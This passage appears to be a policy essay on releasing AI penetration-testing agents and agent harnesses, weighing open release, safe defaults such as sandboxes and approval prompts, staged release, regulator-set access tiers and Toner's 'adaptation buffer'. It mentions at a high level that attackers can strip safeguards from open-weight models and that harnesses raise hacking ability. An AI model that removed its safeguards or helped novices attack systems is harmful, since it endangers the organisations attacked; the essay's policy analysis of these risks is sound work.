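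*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) explains why its researchers openly released an agent that tests networks by attacking them. They argue that human testers are too expensive to employ continuously and that many defenders can't get closed commercial agents such as XBOW. They also argue that the release adds minimal risk because similar tools already exist and are easy to build, and that regulators and other scientists need evidence they can check.

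The argument about access is strong for a small organisation that has no other way to test its systems. The argument about marginal risk is sound for a single release but weaker for a long series. If each of ten new tools lets novices carry out 10% more successful attacks than the one before, the total grows to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10), although each developer can truthfully say that their tool added little. Researchers can sometimes meet the need for evidence without a public release, by sharing the agent with selected colleagues and regulators.

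*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a 2026 paper, argues that defenders need such agents to predict which weaknesses an attacker will find. It also warns that attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and go after obscure systems that were once too much trouble to attack. If so, withholding a defensive tool hurts people who obey the rules more than those who don't.

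There is very little evidence on whether open security tools prevent more harm than they cause. A break-in can leave traces of the tool used, but nobody sees the break-ins that were prevented because a tester found the weakness first. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses a more direct method, giving agents paired attack and repair tasks built around 209 known software flaws. This can show which task an agent does better, but not the net effect of a release, because an attack needs only one vulnerable target, while a repair protects only those who install it.

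The comparison with Metasploit also has limits. An agent can choose and carry out steps that Metasploit's users have to understand, so it probably helps novices more. Most people who install OpenClaw aren't testing anyone's security, so the history of hacking tools offers little guidance about the accidents they might have with it.

### Safe defaults and staged release

A developer could release a harness openly with safe default settings. Beginners would get a sandbox and approval prompts without having to turn them on, and experts would keep nearly all the benefits of open code because they could still change anything. On present evidence, this is the best option for a harness. However, the harness would lose some popularity if the safe defaults made it less convenient, and they would not stop malicious users.

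Warnings are a much weaker substitute. A warning can help someone decide not to install a program, but it doesn't help people who install it anyway to configure it. Steinberger's warning was clear, and beginners still queued outside Tencent's headquarters to get OpenClaw.

Staged release would add a delay between versions for experts and versions for beginners. The developer might publish the code first, commission an audit, and offer a simple installer only after fixing what the auditors found. This copies what worked in the staged release of GPT-2, where each stage produced evidence for the next. It also has the same weakness, since another company can build an installer before the official one is ready.

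Someone has to decide when each stage of a release ends. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors could report unflattering findings without worrying about losing access. A board might suit a large company that releases a few models a year, but it would struggle to keep up with a volunteer project that ships a new version every two days, unless it reviewed only major changes such as a new installer.

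### Restricting the most capable systems

Toh and Jain want regulators, not developers, to decide who can use which AI systems. In their proposal, small teaching models would be open to everyone. Stronger systems for research and business would require more identification as their capability rises. The most capable would be available only to vetted organisations, on servers where the operator can record and stop their use, and nobody could download their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic already run access tiers for cybersecurity, but each sets its own rules.

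The best argument against publishing a model's weights is that a safety test covers only the version that was tested. Once the weights are public, other people can retrain the model, remove its safeguards or connect it to tools, and nobody has to test the result. If the weights stay private, the provider hosting the model can still repair or withdraw it. This is a good reason not to publish the weights of a model that could help a novice cause a disaster.

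The proposal works less well for agents. Toh and Jain rate each system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating on any one of these decides the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>consequences</sub>, *T*<sub>use and safety</sub>)

A system offered for autonomous operation goes straight into the top tier. OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 gives the example of an agent that watches an inbox for emails from a child's school and forwards the important ones. It works unsupervised, so this rule would put it in the same tier as systems for defence and power grids, and a parent couldn't use it.

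A harness can also change a system's tier after release. Someone could legally download a middle-tier model, connect it to OpenClaw and create a top-tier system that no regulator has assessed. To prevent this, regulators would have to ban programs that an expert can write in an afternoon, or restrict much weaker models. The tiers make more sense if access to a model depends only on its dangerous capabilities, and permissions limit what an agent built on it can do.

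Toh and Jain acknowledge that their system would concentrate power in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish in other countries regardless of the rules. They expect the most capable models to spread more slowly and less often under their system. This is a more modest aim than preventing their spread, but it could still be worthwhile if people use the delay well.

### Using the delay to prepare

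*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) argues that the most valuable thing restrictions can offer is a delay before a dangerous ability spreads. The first model with that ability may be extremely expensive to train, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, so a rule meant to stop the spread would have to cover more people and cheaper computers every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

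According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because the weapons depend on a scarce material. A harness would be harder to control because it is a text file that people can copy for free.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She supports limited delays to lengthen it, along with better forecasts of which capabilities are coming. Governments and companies should then use that time to prepare defences, such as by training the operators of essential services, building new security tools and planning how to recover from a large attack. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had earlier made the related argument, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, that controlling who develops and gets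 AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows and also blocks beneficial uses.

She warns that this may not work, because the buffer may be too short or a new technique may suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. A better harness is one such technique. With the same model, OpenSage reproduced about 50% more flaws than OpenHands did. Estimates that open models trail closed ones by about half a year in cyberattack skill may therefore overstate how long defenders have.

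Half a year is enough for some preparations. A booking company could add a check on who is cancelling a reservation, and a harness developer could turn on a sandbox. A hospital with machines that no longer receive security updates probably can't replace them in that time, so it would need to start by disconnecting them from the internet.
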